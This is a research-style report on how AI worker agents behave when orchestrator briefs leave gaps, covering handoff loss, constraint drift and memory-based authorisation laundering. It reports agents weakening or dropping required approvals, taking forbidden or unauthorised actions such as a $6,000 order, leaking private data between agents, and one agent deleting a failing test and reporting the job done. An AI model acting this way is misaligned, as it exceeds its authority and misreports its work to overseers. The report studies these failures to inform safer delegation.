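# Default dispositions of AI agents that take instructions from other agents

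## Orchestrators, workers and the argument about defaults

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a booking service, and looking at the result of each step before choosing the next. Many systems now use several agents for one task. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a person's request into parts and writes instructions for other agents, the workers, which developers usually call subagents. The workers carry out their parts and report back, and the orchestrator combines their reports into an answer.

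A worker gets its instructions from another AI system, and the person who wanted the job done may never read them. One argument is that these instructions leave out a great deal and nobody checks them, so the tendencies the worker acquired in training determine much of what happens.

### How an orchestrated job runs

Coding tools have made the arrangement common. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described it as widely supported and linked to documentation for seven products, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor.

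Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) illustrates the orchestrator-worker pattern with an automated code review. When a programmer submits a change, the orchestrator assigns one worker to look for security holes, another to see whether the tests cover the new code, a third to judge its style and a fourth to check whether it fits the rest of the system. The orchestrator then merges their reports into one review. Each worker ends after completing its one bounded task, so it builds up no familiarity with the project between assignments.

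Developers split work this way largely because of the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for Codex, explains that test logs, exploration notes and error traces bury the useful information in a long conversation, and the model becomes less reliable. A worker can read all that in its own window and return a summary, while the orchestrator keeps the requirements and decisions in its window. The drawback is that the worker may lack the requirements unless the orchestrator writes them down.

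In Claude Code, for example, a worker normally starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's documentation. It doesn't see the user's conversation with Claude or the files Claude has already read, so it works from a message in which Claude summarises the task. Even when the user picks a particular worker by name, the user's message goes to Claude, and Claude writes the worker's instructions. Anthropic tells developers who build their own applications on the same machinery that the task message is the only content they pass from parent to worker, so it has to include any file path, error message or decision the worker needs. Only the worker's final message goes back to the orchestrator, which may condense it further before the user sees anything.

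The one large exception is a "fork", a worker that inherits the whole conversation so far. By default, Claude can start one on its own initiative. Anthropic recommends forks when any other worker would need too much background to be useful. A fork can still face decisions that nobody has settled, but it will have everything the user said before it started.

Claude also decides when to start workers and how many. By default, workers can start other workers, down to three layers below the main conversation, and up to 20 can run at once. An agent in the bottom layer may be following instructions from an agent that itself had only a short message to work from. OpenAI's practice varies by product. As of May 2026, Codex started workers only when the user explicitly asked. A beta feature of OpenAI's API lets a root agent start a tree of workers.

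### The brief and the standing prompt

A worker gets most of its instructions from two texts. The standing prompt (technically, the system prompt) is written in advance by a developer and used for every run of that worker. The brief is the message an orchestrator writes at run time to assign one task. A handoff is the passing of work and information from one agent to another, and the brief is the part that assigns the task.

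Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* includes a two-sentence sample standing prompt for a code reviewer. It tells the worker that it is a code reviewer and asks for "specific, actionable feedback on quality, security, and best practices". A developer could leave that text unchanged for years, so the brief for each task has to identify the change to review. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of an in-house system, describes the same split. The worker's configuration includes a system prompt, while the calling agent writes the prompt for the task and chooses which files the worker can open.

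Real workers often get a little more than these two texts. Most workers in Claude Code also load a snapshot of the state of the code and the project's instruction files, where a team records its house rules. Those files can be treated here as a standing prompt, since people usually wrote them earlier, without this task in mind. But some of the built-in workers, including the ones that search code and plan changes, start without them to stay fast and cheap. If a rule has to reach such a worker, Anthropic advises the user to restate it when asking Claude to delegate, though Claude must still include it in the brief it writes.

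### Gaps and defaults

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to organise a team dinner on Friday and mentions a limit of £40 a head. The assistant, acting as orchestrator, hands the booking to a worker with the brief "Book a table for six near the office, Friday at 7." The worker's standing instructions are to use the reservation tool and return a confirmation number. It finds a restaurant with a free table, but the restaurant requires a non-refundable deposit of £120.

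Neither the brief nor the standing prompt mentions deposits. A gap is a decision that the task requires but neither text settles. The worker could pay the deposit, look for somewhere that doesn't ask for one, or report back before committing any money. A brief is underspecified when several different actions would comply with it, as all three would here. A model's default disposition, or default for short, is what it tends to do when nothing in its instructions settles the matter. If this model usually pays, paying is its default.

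The example has a second gap, with a different cause. The manager set a price limit, which is a constraint (a condition that forbids or limits an action), and the orchestrator knew about it but left it out of the brief. A better brief would have included the limit. The orchestrator had no answer to pass on about the deposit, because nobody had ever thought about it.

A default disposition, as the term is used here, is whatever a model in fact tends to do, including when its developer would rather it did something else. OpenAI uses "default" to mean intended behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, defines defaults as the assistant's "best guess" behaviour when the user or developer hasn't specified a preference. In the same post, OpenAI says it expects models working as agents to fill in the details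 of underspecified instructions on their own, while keeping side effects under control. It concedes that its production models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and partly because models sometimes generalise in unwanted ways.

### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument goes as follows:

1. Briefs are terse.
2. Briefs are underspecified.
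3. No human reviews a brief before it takes effect.
4. The worker acts anyway.

Conclusion: the worker's default dispositions govern what it does.

The argument about defaults depends on gaps in a brief, and length is only a rough guide to those. Short briefs do cause trouble, as Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2025 account of their own research system. But "Run the test suite and list the failures" is short and leaves little to decide, while a two-page brief can still omit the one thing that matters.

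If people don't read briefs, they can't catch the gaps in them. Even if they did read them, they would miss some gaps. A manager who read "Book a table for six near the office" might well notice that the price limit had been left out. She would be less likely to notice that the brief didn't mention deposits, because she hadn't thought of deposits either.

The claim that the worker acts anyway is less straightforward than it looks. Anthropic doesn't give Claude Code's workers, except forks, the tool that Claude uses to ask the user questions. A worker can still end its run and report the problem to the orchestrator, but unless someone has written a rule about when to stop, the model's default determines whether it does. The conclusion could therefore hold even if workers often stopped to check, since that caution would also come from a default. The fourth premise adds urgency, because the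 deposit is gone before anyone can object.

### Two readings of the conclusion

On the weak reading, defaults decide whatever the brief and the standing prompt leave open. This is nearly true by the definitions of "gap" and "default". The main exceptions come from limits outside the instructions. A booking worker with no means of payment can't pay a deposit, whatever it is inclined to do, and the sample code reviewer has tools for reading and searching files but none for editing them. Permission settings can also stop an action until a person approves it.

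The strong reading, that defaults decide the outcome of the job, is much harder to establish. The gaps in the instructions would have to contain decisions that matter, and many don't. If the worker picks one of two equally good restaurants, nobody will care which. Bad choices would also have to go uncorrected. An orchestrator can read a worker's report, spot a problem and send the worker back, but only if the report mentions the choice. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, supplies orchestrators with a standing text that recommends delegating when only the output matters and the intermediate steps don't. A choice made in a gap is very often an intermediate step, so the report may leave it out.

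None of the four premises shows that models have different defaults. If every model would pay the deposit, the default would still determine the result, but swapping one model for another would change nothing. Someone deciding whether it matters which model is used as the worker therefore needs evidence that their defaults differ.

The counterargument is that developers can write better specifications, and orchestrators can use structured task formats with fixed fields for details such as the goal, limits, permitted tools and form of the result. Defaults then decide only what these instructions leave open, which may be too little to matter if the instructions cover enough.

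This is a serious objection to the strong reading, though not the weak one, because it reduces the number of situations that defaults govern. OpenAI says it writes detailed policies, even for models that could work out the right behaviour themselves, because specificity reduces variation across similar prompts. But the company also doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters, and expects reliability to depend increasingly on dispositions such as communicating uncertainty well and respecting the scope of one's authority.

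### The parallel debate about AI character

A very similar dispute already exists about instructions from people. In *The importance of AI character*, written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that the character of AI systems will have large effects on society. They use "character" to mean a set of "stable behavioural dispositions" that shapes, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations involving choice, ambiguity or conflicting considerations.

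Their definition of "character" is broader than "default disposition". It includes the scaffolding around a model, such as its system prompt and any filters on its output. It also covers a collection of AIs that functions as a single entity, which could be an entire orchestrator-worker system. If a standing prompt forbids deposits, that rule is part of the system's character under their definition. In this report's terms, the rule fills a gap in the instructions, so the default no longer applies.

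The objection they take most seriously is that outside pressures will constrain AI behaviour so tightly that character makes only a marginal difference. One pressure is competition, which will lead companies to build whatever sells, satisfies users or wins wars. The other is human instruction. Character can have little effect on a task with a verifiably correct output, and people who dislike how an AI behaves can often override that behaviour by rewriting the system prompt, fine-tuning the model or dividing up the task.

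In the part of the paper on loose constraints, MacAskill and Davidson reply that these pressures narrow the range of behaviour without settling it. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. There may be only a handful of leading AI companies, perhaps just one at the crucial time, which would weaken competition. Instructions also leave room for variation, because people often start a task without fully specified goals and discover what they want as they go. Someone who asks an AI whom to vote for may have only weak views about how to think the question through, and would be content with many kinds of answer. MacAskill and Davidson expect the same pattern across many kinds of goals. They argue this from examples and offer no measurements, and they grant that the constraints are significant.

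They say that future AIs will regularly face high-stakes situations in which "instructions from above are absent or contradictory", and they list choosing among reasonable ways of satisfying a request as one route by which character has effects. But every instruction they discuss comes from a human, so extending their reply to workers that take briefs from another AI system is an inference they don't make.

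The inference is plausible but not automatic. They think instructions are loose because people haven't made up their minds. That fits the deposit but not the price limit, which the manager had decided on and the orchestrator failed to mention. Better briefs could close that kind of gap. They also list dividing up the task among the ways users get round an AI's character, but orchestrators divide up tasks as a normal part of their work. A worker with excellent dispositions may therefore see only one harmless-looking piece of a job and have no reason to act on them.

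## What orchestrators write in a brief and what they leave out

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025), an account of Claude's Research feature, gives an early example of a brief that was too short. A lead agent plans an investigation and starts several workers, which search the web in parallel. Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent write simple briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

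In this brief, the orchestrator didn't specify which shortage the user meant, and different workers interpreted it differently. The orchestrator also left out what the other workers were doing, which it knew and they had no way to find out. Workers in that system couldn't coordinate, and the orchestrator couldn't steer them while they ran, so nobody noticed the overlap until the workers had finished.

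Anthropic responded by telling the lead agent what every brief must contain, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved. Anthropic gave no figure for how often the problem occurred, so the episode is only anecdotal evidence, but its causes still exist.

### Why briefs leave things out

The orchestrator knows things the worker doesn't. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally for a system that answers hard research questions. The orchestrator samples its next step from π(· | q, H), where π is the model, q is the user's question and H is everything the orchestrator has thought, done and found so far. The worker is the same model π, but it starts from the brief b alone. It doesn't know anything in H that the orchestrator leaves out of b, unless it finds the same information itself.

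Lan and colleagues report that when a brief contained only a task instruction, workers tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts that the orchestrator had already confirmed. The brief also needed to include why the subtask mattered, what the orchestrator had established and which leads it had ruled out.

It's hard to say how much incomplete briefs hurt performance. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without any workers. It scored 50.0 when it could start workers but had no guidance on using them, and 57.7 with the full set of instructions, which required thorough briefs. But those instructions also encouraged the model to delegate more often and required workers to cite their sources, so better briefs may account for only part of the improvement.

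Orchestrators leave some information out deliberately. They delegate partly to keep long search results out of their own context windows, and a worker that received the orchestrator's whole history would start with a crowded window and inherit the orchestrator's mistakes. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, studied workers that inherit a full conversation, including conclusions the orchestrator has since abandoned. A worker that acts on one of those conclusions goes wrong even when the right answer is in the evidence it already has. Full inheritance hurt some of the smaller models Hu tested, which is a reason not to assume that passing on the whole conversation will fix a brief that leaves out too much.

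Cost also gives orchestrators a reason to leave things out. AI companies bill by the token, a unit of text, and a brief uses tokens both when the orchestrator writes it and when the worker reads it. Anthropic found in 2025 that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Cost is a reasonable explanation for why orchestrators don't paste in everything they know, but it doesn't explain well why one would leave out the manager's £40 limit, which takes a handful of words and costs almost nothing compared with the worker's own searching.

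A more likely explanation for small omissions is that the orchestrator doesn't distinguish information only it has from information the worker also has. The price limit is in its context window with everything else, and nothing marks it as missing from the worker's. This is a conjecture about the model's internal processing, but it fits the failures researchers have recorded.

An orchestrator on a long job may also have lost the detail itself. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, used a team of agents to turn a theorem from quantum physics into a proof that software could check line by line. When the orchestrator's conversation neared the limit of its context window, the system replaced the older exchanges with a summary. The project kept anything it needed to remember in separate files, because the orchestrator could no longer be relied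 on to have it in view. (Summaries can also weaken a rule without dropping it, which is a different problem.)

### Counting the details that go missing

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents for businesses, comes closest to a measurement. The model being tested interviews a simulated customer, explores the customer's systems and produces a working program, such as one that checks documents against company policy. In the researchers' own set-up, an orchestrator runs the interview and hands the coding to a worker.

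The worker sees only what the orchestrator writes in two free-text fields, "task" and "context". Each assignment starts a new conversation, although files from earlier assignments stay in the workspace. The orchestrator has standing guidance to write clear, specific task descriptions and include relevant context, but no instruction to copy anything word for word.

Most of what an orchestrator might forget to pass on, such as a business rule or one of the customer's answers, is hard to track automatically. Srivastava and colleagues therefore tracked the names of data fields, which have to be passed on exactly. The orchestrator's system prompt specifies that the contents of an attached document arrive in a field called "file_data", and a program that looks for the document under any other name finds nothing. The field names that the customer's systems expect in the program's answers must also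 be exact, and the orchestrator has to get those from the customer.

They checked 292 builds by seven models and sorted the failures by cause:

- Handoff loss: the orchestrator had the field name, but none of its messages to a worker contained it.
- Information never obtained: the orchestrator didn't get the name from the customer in the first place.
- Implementation error: the orchestrator passed the name on and the worker still got it wrong.

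Handoff loss affected 29 of the 292 builds (9.9%). All 29 involved the attachment field. Failures involving answer fields had other causes. In 19 cases the orchestrator had never obtained the names, and in 6 the worker made the error.

The 9.9% figure understates the problem because four of the seven tasks had no attachments and so no attachment field to lose. Among the 126 builds with attachments, the rate was 23%. The 9.9% figure is also a lower bound on lost context in general, since the audit looked only for literal field names.

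The compliance-review task accounted for 24 of the 29 losses. The customer-calls task also used attachments but had only one loss in 42 builds. This may be because the written specification for customer calls mentioned "file_data" by name, whereas the one for compliance review had no section on the interface. Orchestrators apparently left out a detail more often when it appeared only in their general instructions than when the task specification repeated it.

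In one compliance build by Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator didn't specify where the program would find the document. It wrote, "The document text is whatever is in the input." The worker guessed and wrote code that looked under "content", "data" and "b64". The guesses were sensible but wrong, so the finished program never saw the document it was supposed to review, and it scored 0.37. In a sibling build, the orchestrator told the worker to decode the file data, and that program scored 0.50.

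On the compliance task, builds with a handoff loss averaged 0.18, while the rest averaged 0.44. The loss probably caused only part of this difference, because weaker models lost the field more often and also write worse programs for other reasons.

The handoff seems to cause the missed attachments. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that reads the specification can also write the code. None of the three ever failed to read an attachment there. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use the field when they could see its name.

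### What changes as models improve

Each model made 18 builds on the tasks with attachments. GPT-OSS-120B lost the field in 8 of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 4 each. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it.

If the trend holds, orchestrators will soon pass on nearly every explicit fact that they have and the worker needs, which would weaken any argument about defaults that rests on careless omissions. *The Harness Effect* (2026) offers similar evidence. It scored six models on how reliably they delegate, and scores ranged from 0.42 for the weakest model to 0.86 for the strongest.

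Eighteen builds is a small sample, so a model that loses the field one time in ten would still have about a 15% chance of completing all 18 without a loss. A model can also delegate well overall and still drop details. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85 in *The Harness Effect*, almost level with the leader, yet it lost the field in a third of its builds in the other study. A field name is also about the easiest detail to pass on, because it's short and the orchestrator can copy it exactly, so other details may be lost more often.

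Srivastava and colleagues suspect that even Opus 5 loses other kinds of context, because it scored lower in their set-up than in Claude Code. The evidence is mixed, because Opus 5 scored lower only when it also had instructions to test and improve its own program (44.7, against 59.1 in Claude Code). Without those instructions, it scored higher in their set-up (55.7, against 51.7 in Claude Code).

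The more important limit is that an orchestrator can pass on only what it knows. Suppose two guests at the team dinner are vegetarian. The manager knows this, but she doesn't think to mention it and the orchestrator doesn't ask. The worker's brief will then leave this out, however carefully the orchestrator writes it.

Models still aren't very good at asking about requirements. Opus 5 did best of the models in AppSci-Bench, but it drew out only 65% of the relevant requirements from the simulated customer. Human participants, who could use an AI coding assistant, got 83%. When the researchers skipped the interview and supplied the full specification at the start, scores for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose by 7 to 20 points out of 100. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance.

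So better models probably close the gaps that come from forgetting to pass something on. They have improved less at handling requirements that nobody asked about. Neither improvement helps with the restaurant's deposit, because the manager hadn't thought about it either.

### Are briefs really terse?

The first premise, that briefs are terse, is harder to assess than the second because nobody appears to have published figures on how long briefs are. The studies above look at what briefs contain or how well delegation works. Without counts from systems in everyday use, the premise rests on anecdotes such as the semiconductor one.

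Plenty of advice favours fuller briefs. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, instructs its orchestrators to make every brief "self-contained". The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a brief state, among other things, which sources a worker may use and when it should stop and report uncertainty. It also warns against delegating "fix everything". Such advice shows what people want from a brief but gives little evidence of what orchestrators write.

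In at least one system, though, a worker could receive a lot of information. The orchestrator that Lu and colleagues used could attach a style guide, an earlier worker's notes and a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples.

The best evidence against terseness is that orchestrators add details nobody gave them. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on simple factual questions. In one set, the user listed book titles and asked when each came out, without saying they were books. The orchestrator couldn't search the web, so it wrote a brief for a worker that could.

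The orchestrators often added details the user had left out. GPT-5 specified the medium, such as "book" or "novel", in up to 98% of its briefs about books published before its training data ended. These additions were usually right and may well have helped the worker. For books that came out later, GPT-5 was guessing, and only 4 to 6% of the media it specified were correct.

One user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told the worker to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The worker followed the brief and correctly reported 2015, but that was the wrong answer to the user's question. The brief left out nothing important, but it identified the wrong work. A vaguer brief that only repeated the title might have done better, because the worker could have discovered the novel on its own.

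Across all four sets of questions, a single agent that searched the web itself answered 75% of the more recent questions correctly, compared with 66% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 64% when it could choose whether to delegate. The three arrangements were nearly equal on older questions. Mistaken briefs explain only part of the drop. For example, workers also couldn't open some pages, and the orchestrator learned of this only if they mentioned it.

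### The orchestrator's defaults shape the brief

The original argument concerns only the worker's defaults, but the orchestrator is also a model with incomplete instructions, and it has to decide what to include, leave out and make up. When the user didn't specify that the titles were books, the orchestrator, GPT-5, guessed instead of passing the uncertainty on to the worker, so the worker's defaults about ambiguous titles were never used.

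The same thing could happen with the dinner. Suppose the orchestrator had written, "Book a table for six near the office, Friday at 7, and pay a deposit if they ask for one." The worker would pay the £120 on clear instructions, even though the manager still hadn't decided whether to pay a deposit. The orchestrator would have settled that question by its own default when it wrote the brief, but someone who read only the brief might conclude that good specification had left no room for defaults.

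In experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, the amount of detail orchestrators added varied a lot by model, and GPT-5 added the most. From running one project, Lu and colleagues had the impression that Claude Opus 4.6 was a better orchestrator than GPT-5.2 and that GPT-5.5 later closed the gap, but they did not make a controlled comparison.

Training can also change these habits. Lan and colleagues collected transcripts in which an orchestrator had been told to write thorough briefs, kept those that ended in a correct answer, and trained a smaller model on them. They aimed to build good delegation, including good briefing, into the model itself. To the extent that this works, the orchestrator writes thorough briefs by default.

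The worker's defaults still matter even when the brief is specific. GPT-5 told another worker to find the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is really a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The worker found evidence of the novel three times in its searches. Instead of reporting that the brief seemed mistaken, it guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave the user that answer.

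## How constraints weaken between agents

An orchestrator can include a constraint in a brief but word it so that it no longer forbids anything. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to send out a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. Policy requires a security review before any external sharing, and the approval is missing. The agent that reviews the request correctly flags the problem. The agent that writes the handoff then calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after" and adds that it shouldn't block the deadline. The worker acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

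A search for missing details, like the audit of field names in AppSci-Bench, would miss the problem with this handoff because the approval is in the text. The same could happen with the team dinner. If the orchestrator writes "they'd like to keep it around £40 a head", the brief includes the manager's limit, but a worker that books a £48 menu has arguably complied.

This failure only partly fits the argument about defaults. The handoff wrongly settles whether to send the vendor summary, so the worker has no gap to fill. The outcome then depends on how far the worker defers to instructions that mention an unmet condition but dismiss it. That deference can also be a default, but it differs from the tendency to guess or ask when the instructions don't cover something.

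### What makes a constraint binding

Sun and colleagues break this kind of constraint into four parts:

- Stop status: the action must not go ahead yet.
- Prerequisite: what has to happen first, such as a security approval.
- Responsible authority: who can grant the approval.
- Fallback: what the worker may do in the meantime, such as requesting the approval.

For the restaurant deposit, a complete constraint would be "Don't pay a deposit unless the manager agrees; if the restaurant wants one, report back." The statement "The manager hasn't approved a deposit" includes the required approval and who must give it, but a worker could read it as background information.

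Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the wider problem constraint drift, which they define as a safety constraint losing its "operational force" as a job passes through a system of agents. A constraint has operational force when the agent has it available while acting, it applies to the permission the agent is using, the system can check the action against it, and a record shows afterwards why the system allowed the action. A constraint can fail to meet any of these conditions even though its text remains in the original prompt.

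Most of the paper's examples come from coding. A rule against deleting files outside the login module becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary. A worker with permission to inspect the production settings ends up with permission to edit them. The paper calls this authority drift. It also describes drift in messages between agents, in audit records and in the pursuit of task success, as when an agent deletes a failing test and reports that the job is done.

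The data in Li and colleagues' position paper cover only part of its theory. They replayed 4,979 recorded runs from a test of privacy leaks. Filtering the final output cut leaks there from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but private information still leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of runs. This is good evidence that agents can leak private information along the way even when the final answer contains none. They did not test whether permissions widen when one agent delegates to another.

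### Weakening a constraint on purpose

Sun and colleagues tested handoffs directly, using synthetic office tasks that involved, for example, restricted documents, exports of customer data and changes to audit logs. Each task had an unresolved constraint and a fixed list of actions that the policy forbade. A reviewer with the full context identified the constraint. A second model call wrote the handoff, and a third, acting as the worker, chose an action. The worker was given the goal and the handoff but not the full policy.

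The experiment consisted of 1,296 episodes on six model configurations, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without extended reasoning. The reviewer got the constraint right in every episode, so none of the failures came from an agent missing the problem at the start.

What varied was the situation in which the model wrote the handoff. In "ownership deferral", it left the unresolved approval to the next agent, which turned a named person's duty into an optional check. In "multihop compression", the constraint went through several rounds of summary. Sun and colleagues counted a constraint as deactivated if the handoff reduced it to a caveat, put it off until later or left out what the worker needed to act on it. These are the results for most of the conditions:

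| How the handoff treated the constraint | Constraint deactivated | Worker chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Left the approval to the next agent (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it several times (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
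| Cited a similar case from the past | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Presented a consensus to proceed | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Put the deadline first | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Summarised it but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Multihop compression deactivated more constraints than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. One possible explanation is that apparent permission leads to more forbidden actions than an unclear rule does. Sun and colleagues describe an ownership-deferral handoff in which an old note looked like authorisation to proceed. But the difference may not be robust, because the "hops" in the main experiment were simulated within a single model response. When the researchers rebuilt the workflow in two common agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, multihop compression led to forbidden actions at least as often as ownership deferral did. That evidence is also weak,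 because they ran only eight episodes per condition in each framework.

Deactivation also includes omission, and a breakdown by part of the constraint suggests that omission accounts for much of it. Under multihop compression, the prerequisite disappeared or weakened in 73.6% of handoffs. The vendor example better matches the handoffs that repeated that the risk was low, in which the stop status disappeared or weakened in 63.9% of cases and the prerequisite in only 37.5%. At least a quarter of those handoffs therefore still mentioned the missing approval but lost or weakened the instruction to stop. In the conditions with a single handoff, which include ownership deferral, the prerequisite was lost or weakened more often than the stop status. The headline figures therefore measure damage to constraints in general.

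Five AI judges assessed 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from, and their assessments supported the basic finding. By majority vote, they judged that the constraint had been deactivated in 1.6% of the handoffs meant to preserve it and in 90.4% of the altered or partly repaired ones. The judges often disagreed with the researchers' scoring program about whether a handoff still identified who was responsible for the approval.

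Results varied widely by model. Pooled over all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning deactivated 64.8% of constraints and chose forbidden actions in 58.3% of episodes. GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7% and never chose a forbidden action. Each episode used a single model configuration, so these figures reflect both how a model writes handoffs and how it acts on them.

### How often it happens without a push

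Sun and colleagues created conditions that encourage agents to weaken constraints, so their percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied a less contrived case. An agent on a long job wrote a summary for the instance of the model that would take over, and no one pressed it to play down a rule. A ledger recorded which actions were allowed.

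On new tasks, one small open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a false authorisation in 1 of 1,044 summaries (0.1%), and another, gpt-oss-20b, did so in 14 of 1,094 (1.3%). Both models more often invented restrictions, which made the successor's instructions too strict, in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries respectively. Chu regards these rates as lower bounds, because AI readers examined only the summaries that a program had flagged. The study also didn't count constraints that a summary left out. Still, the rates are far below those in the induced handoffs.

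The rare false authorisations sometimes led to unauthorised actions. In one task, a man called Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval, but the summary still recorded him as having approved it on one condition. The next instance renamed the folder in two of four runs, but in none after Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Across two sets of replays, the same edit cut unauthorised actions from 24 of 120 runs to 7. Chu chose to pool those sets after seeing the results, and every case that improved came from gpt-oss-20b. Two larger models produced 12 false authorisations between them, and their successors never acted on any, but 11 of the 12 came from a task on which gpt-oss-20b seldom acted either.

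Constraints weaken more often in memory systems, which condense past conversations into notes for later use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems. A note such as "The user lives in Seattle" reads the same whether it came from the user or an outside document, but only the user's own statement should permit a change to their profile. On average, the systems gave a claim more authority than its source allowed in 17.8% of cases, with model averages ranging from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with privacy, where compressed handoffs kept the facts but lost limits on who could see them.

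A constraint can also weaken before the orchestrator writes the brief. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) compared how well agents followed prohibitions and requirements as a conversation grew longer. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with the requirements stayed at 100%. If orchestrators behave similarly, one that has been working for a long time may give a prohibition too little weight when it delegates, even if the prohibition is still in its context window.

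*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested single models on tasks with a written brief. The models restated the brief's constraints with 97.3% accuracy, but some broke them anyway. An orchestrator might likewise restate the rules correctly and still write a brief that undermines them, although the study didn't involve handoffs.

### When the rule survives and the fact behind it doesn't

A constraint can also stop working because the agent that holds it doesn't know that it applies. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, studied this with simulated bank compliance checks, where agents had to establish who a customer was and look for signs of money laundering. The agents had the bank's full policy manual in their prompts, but they could lose a fact about the case, such as the existence of a hidden owner, that made one of the rules apply.

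Li and Wang compared a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and an orchestrator with workers. In cases where some agent had found the relevant fact, they measured how often it was lost in handoffs before reaching the agent that made the decision. With Qwen2.5-32B, an open model compressed to run on less hardware, this happened in 0 of 16 cases for the single agent, 9 of 16 (56%) for the pipeline, and 22 of 26 (85%) for the orchestrator with workers. The single agent could not lose a fact this way because it has no handoffs.

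Agents in the orchestrator set-up found a relevant fact in 27 of 100 cases, compared with 16 for the single agent, but they then lost it in 22 of those 27.

Losing a fact made the system too lax or too strict, depending on the fact. In one group of cases, the missing fact was a hidden owner whom the bank should have screened, and the system failed to escalate. In another, a customer's name matched that of a politically exposed person, someone whose public position calls for extra checks, but the date of birth and nationality showed that they were different people. When the handoffs lost that mismatch, the system escalated an innocent customer.

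This makes the problem harder to fix by making workers more cautious. A worker that stops whenever something looks suspicious would catch the hidden owner, if it heard about him, but would also block the innocent customer. Each decision could look reasonable given the information available to the agent making it.

The 85% figure comes from a weak model, and the stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost only 1 fact in 30 in the pipeline and 1 in 18 with an orchestrator. The counts are small, and both models did poorly at the overall job, with only 8 of 596 main episodes meeting the researchers' full standard for success. Li and Wang acknowledge that they haven't shown the effect in frontier models. Their results suggest that capable models will lose far fewer of these facts, much as better orchestrators dropped fewer field names.

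### Why several handoffs are worse than one

In Claude Code, a worker can start workers of its own, so a constraint may pass through several briefs. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) shows how an error builds up when each writer works from the last version of a record. In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", though the entry has no authority to change anyone's permissions. The model updating the record adds refreshments to the list of what the buyer may order, and another agent places a $6,000 order for them.

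When a model wrote a free-text record from the whole history, agents using the record carried out 1.3% of the unauthorised requests they received. When it updated the previous record one piece at a time, they carried out 14.9%. With records structured into fixed fields, the rates were 0.8% and 27.7%. The fields gave no protection when the model entered the wrong permission.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) found much the same with knowledge that agents had to work out for themselves. Eight agents explored a small simulated world with hidden rules, one after another, each leaving a 300-character note for the next. They learned less than a single agent that remembered all eight attempts. Most of this loss came from summarising summaries. In the worlds where the loss was largest, letting each writer consult the full record recovered 70% to 82% of it without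 lengthening the notes.

Liu studied rules about how a world works, and prohibitions may behave differently. Still, both studies support letting each writer go back to the original material. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from MasDrift, a benchmark of delegation between agents, that tying each step back to the original request reduces unauthorised actions.

### Repairing the brief or the worker

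Sun and colleagues also tested two ways to prevent the forbidden actions. They took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two workers, giving 128 runs per treatment. Some treatments added the missing parts of the constraint to the handoff, while others left the handoff alone and changed the worker's instructions or the permission information it could see.

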